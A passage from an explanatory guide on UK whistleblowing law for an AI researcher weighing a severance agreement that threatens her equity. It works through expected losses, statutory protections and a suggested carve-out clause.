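Assume that she signs, speaks to a regulator and has a 30% chance of losing her shares for good. Nobody knows the true figure, since no court appears to have decided such a case. Her expected loss is:

0.30 × £600,000 = £180,000

That is three times what the company paid her, before legal costs. She would either keep all her shares or lose them all, so the average understates the risk to someone who can't afford to lose £600,000.

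If the chance of forfeiture were 10%, the expected loss from speaking would fall to £60,000, the same as the severance payment, so someone certain to speak would break even by signing, before costs. At 30%, the expected loss is £180,000, so signing pays on average only if she thinks the chance that she will ever speak is less than one in three. A colleague who knows of no danger might reasonably take the money and then discover one after signing.

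The simplest way for her to avoid this risk is not to sign, because her existing equity agreement has no such forfeiture term. She would give up only £60,000 that she doesn't yet have, although the confidentiality clause in her employment contract would still bind her. Daniel Kokotajlo had a worse choice at OpenAI, where refusing to sign put equity he already held at risk.

### What if one fact were different?

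If the researcher is a contractor, she can use section 43J only if she counts as a "worker". If the company is one client of her own consultancy, she probably has to rely on the common-law public-interest defence. If an agency supplied her, section 43K probably covers her. Having her own company would not necessarily exclude her, because in *Keppel Seghers v Hinds* (2014) the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied that section to a safety adviser who worked through both an agency and his own company.

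If she instead wants to tell a journalist that a manager sexually harassed her, the date she signs the severance agreement matters most. If she signs in December 2026, section 202A won't apply, and she will have to meet the whistleblowing conditions for going to the press. If she signs after the section takes effect in January 2027, the agreement can't stop her from speaking unless it is an excepted agreement. Signing later may not protect her shares, though, because section 202A also covers only agreements between a worker and an employer.

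Suppose a manager assaults her to make her drop her complaint. Section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 lets her tell the police, whatever the severance agreement says. This is useful because ordinary police forces are not prescribed persons. Section 17 may also override the equity agreement, although the parent could argue that Delaware law governs that document. Until the wider ban starts in January, section 17 won't cover telling a journalist about the assault. Neither the current section 17 nor the wider ban gives her a general right to reveal the test results.

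Finally, the paper describing the tests might contain classified material from a government project. She would then have to consider the Official Secrets Act 1989 first, because a disclosure that is a crime can't qualify for protection, even if she makes it to her lawyer or an MP. For someone working on a government contract, the main offences cover damaging disclosures made without lawful authority about subjects such as defence or international relations. A classification stamp therefore doesn't prove that a disclosure is criminal, and the company's own "secret" label is even weaker evidence. But the Act has no public-interest defence, so she should get official authorisation before showing anyone the material. She may be able to report the omission without including the classified material.

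### What to ask for before signing

She has most bargaining power before she signs. A standard carve-out might not bind the parent or mention AISI, so she could ask both companies to sign this:

> Nothing in this agreement, your employment contract or your equity agreement stops you from reporting a danger to the public or a suspected breach of the law to a lawyer, a prescribed person, an MP, the police or the AI Security Institute. Our whistleblowing procedure authorises you to report to the AI Security Institute without telling us first. Neither company will cancel, reclaim, buy back or block the sale of your shares because you make such a report. This paragraph overrides anything inconsistent in the other documents. English law governs it.

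The second sentence is meant to bring reports to AISI within section 43C(2). The third covers pressure on her short of cancelling the shares. Neither gives her a general right to go to the press. To reduce the risk of doing so, she could ask the companies to cap any penalty at the £60,000 she receives. With the same 30% chance of losing, her expected loss would fall from £180,000 to £18,000.

She should also ask her lawyer:

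- Can the parent cancel my shares under the existing equity agreement, or only if I sign the amendment?
- Does the waiver cover future retaliation for something I have already reported?
- Which prescribed person fits my concern, and should I report it before I sign?
- Which test records may I lawfully keep or show to a regulator?
- Could the parent take a dispute to arbitration in the US?
- Would waiting until the new laws start in January give me more freedom to speak?

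An English employment solicitor may not be able to advise on the Delaware agreement, so the researcher may need an American lawyer as well. An employer's usual contribution towards legal advice is unlikely to pay for both.
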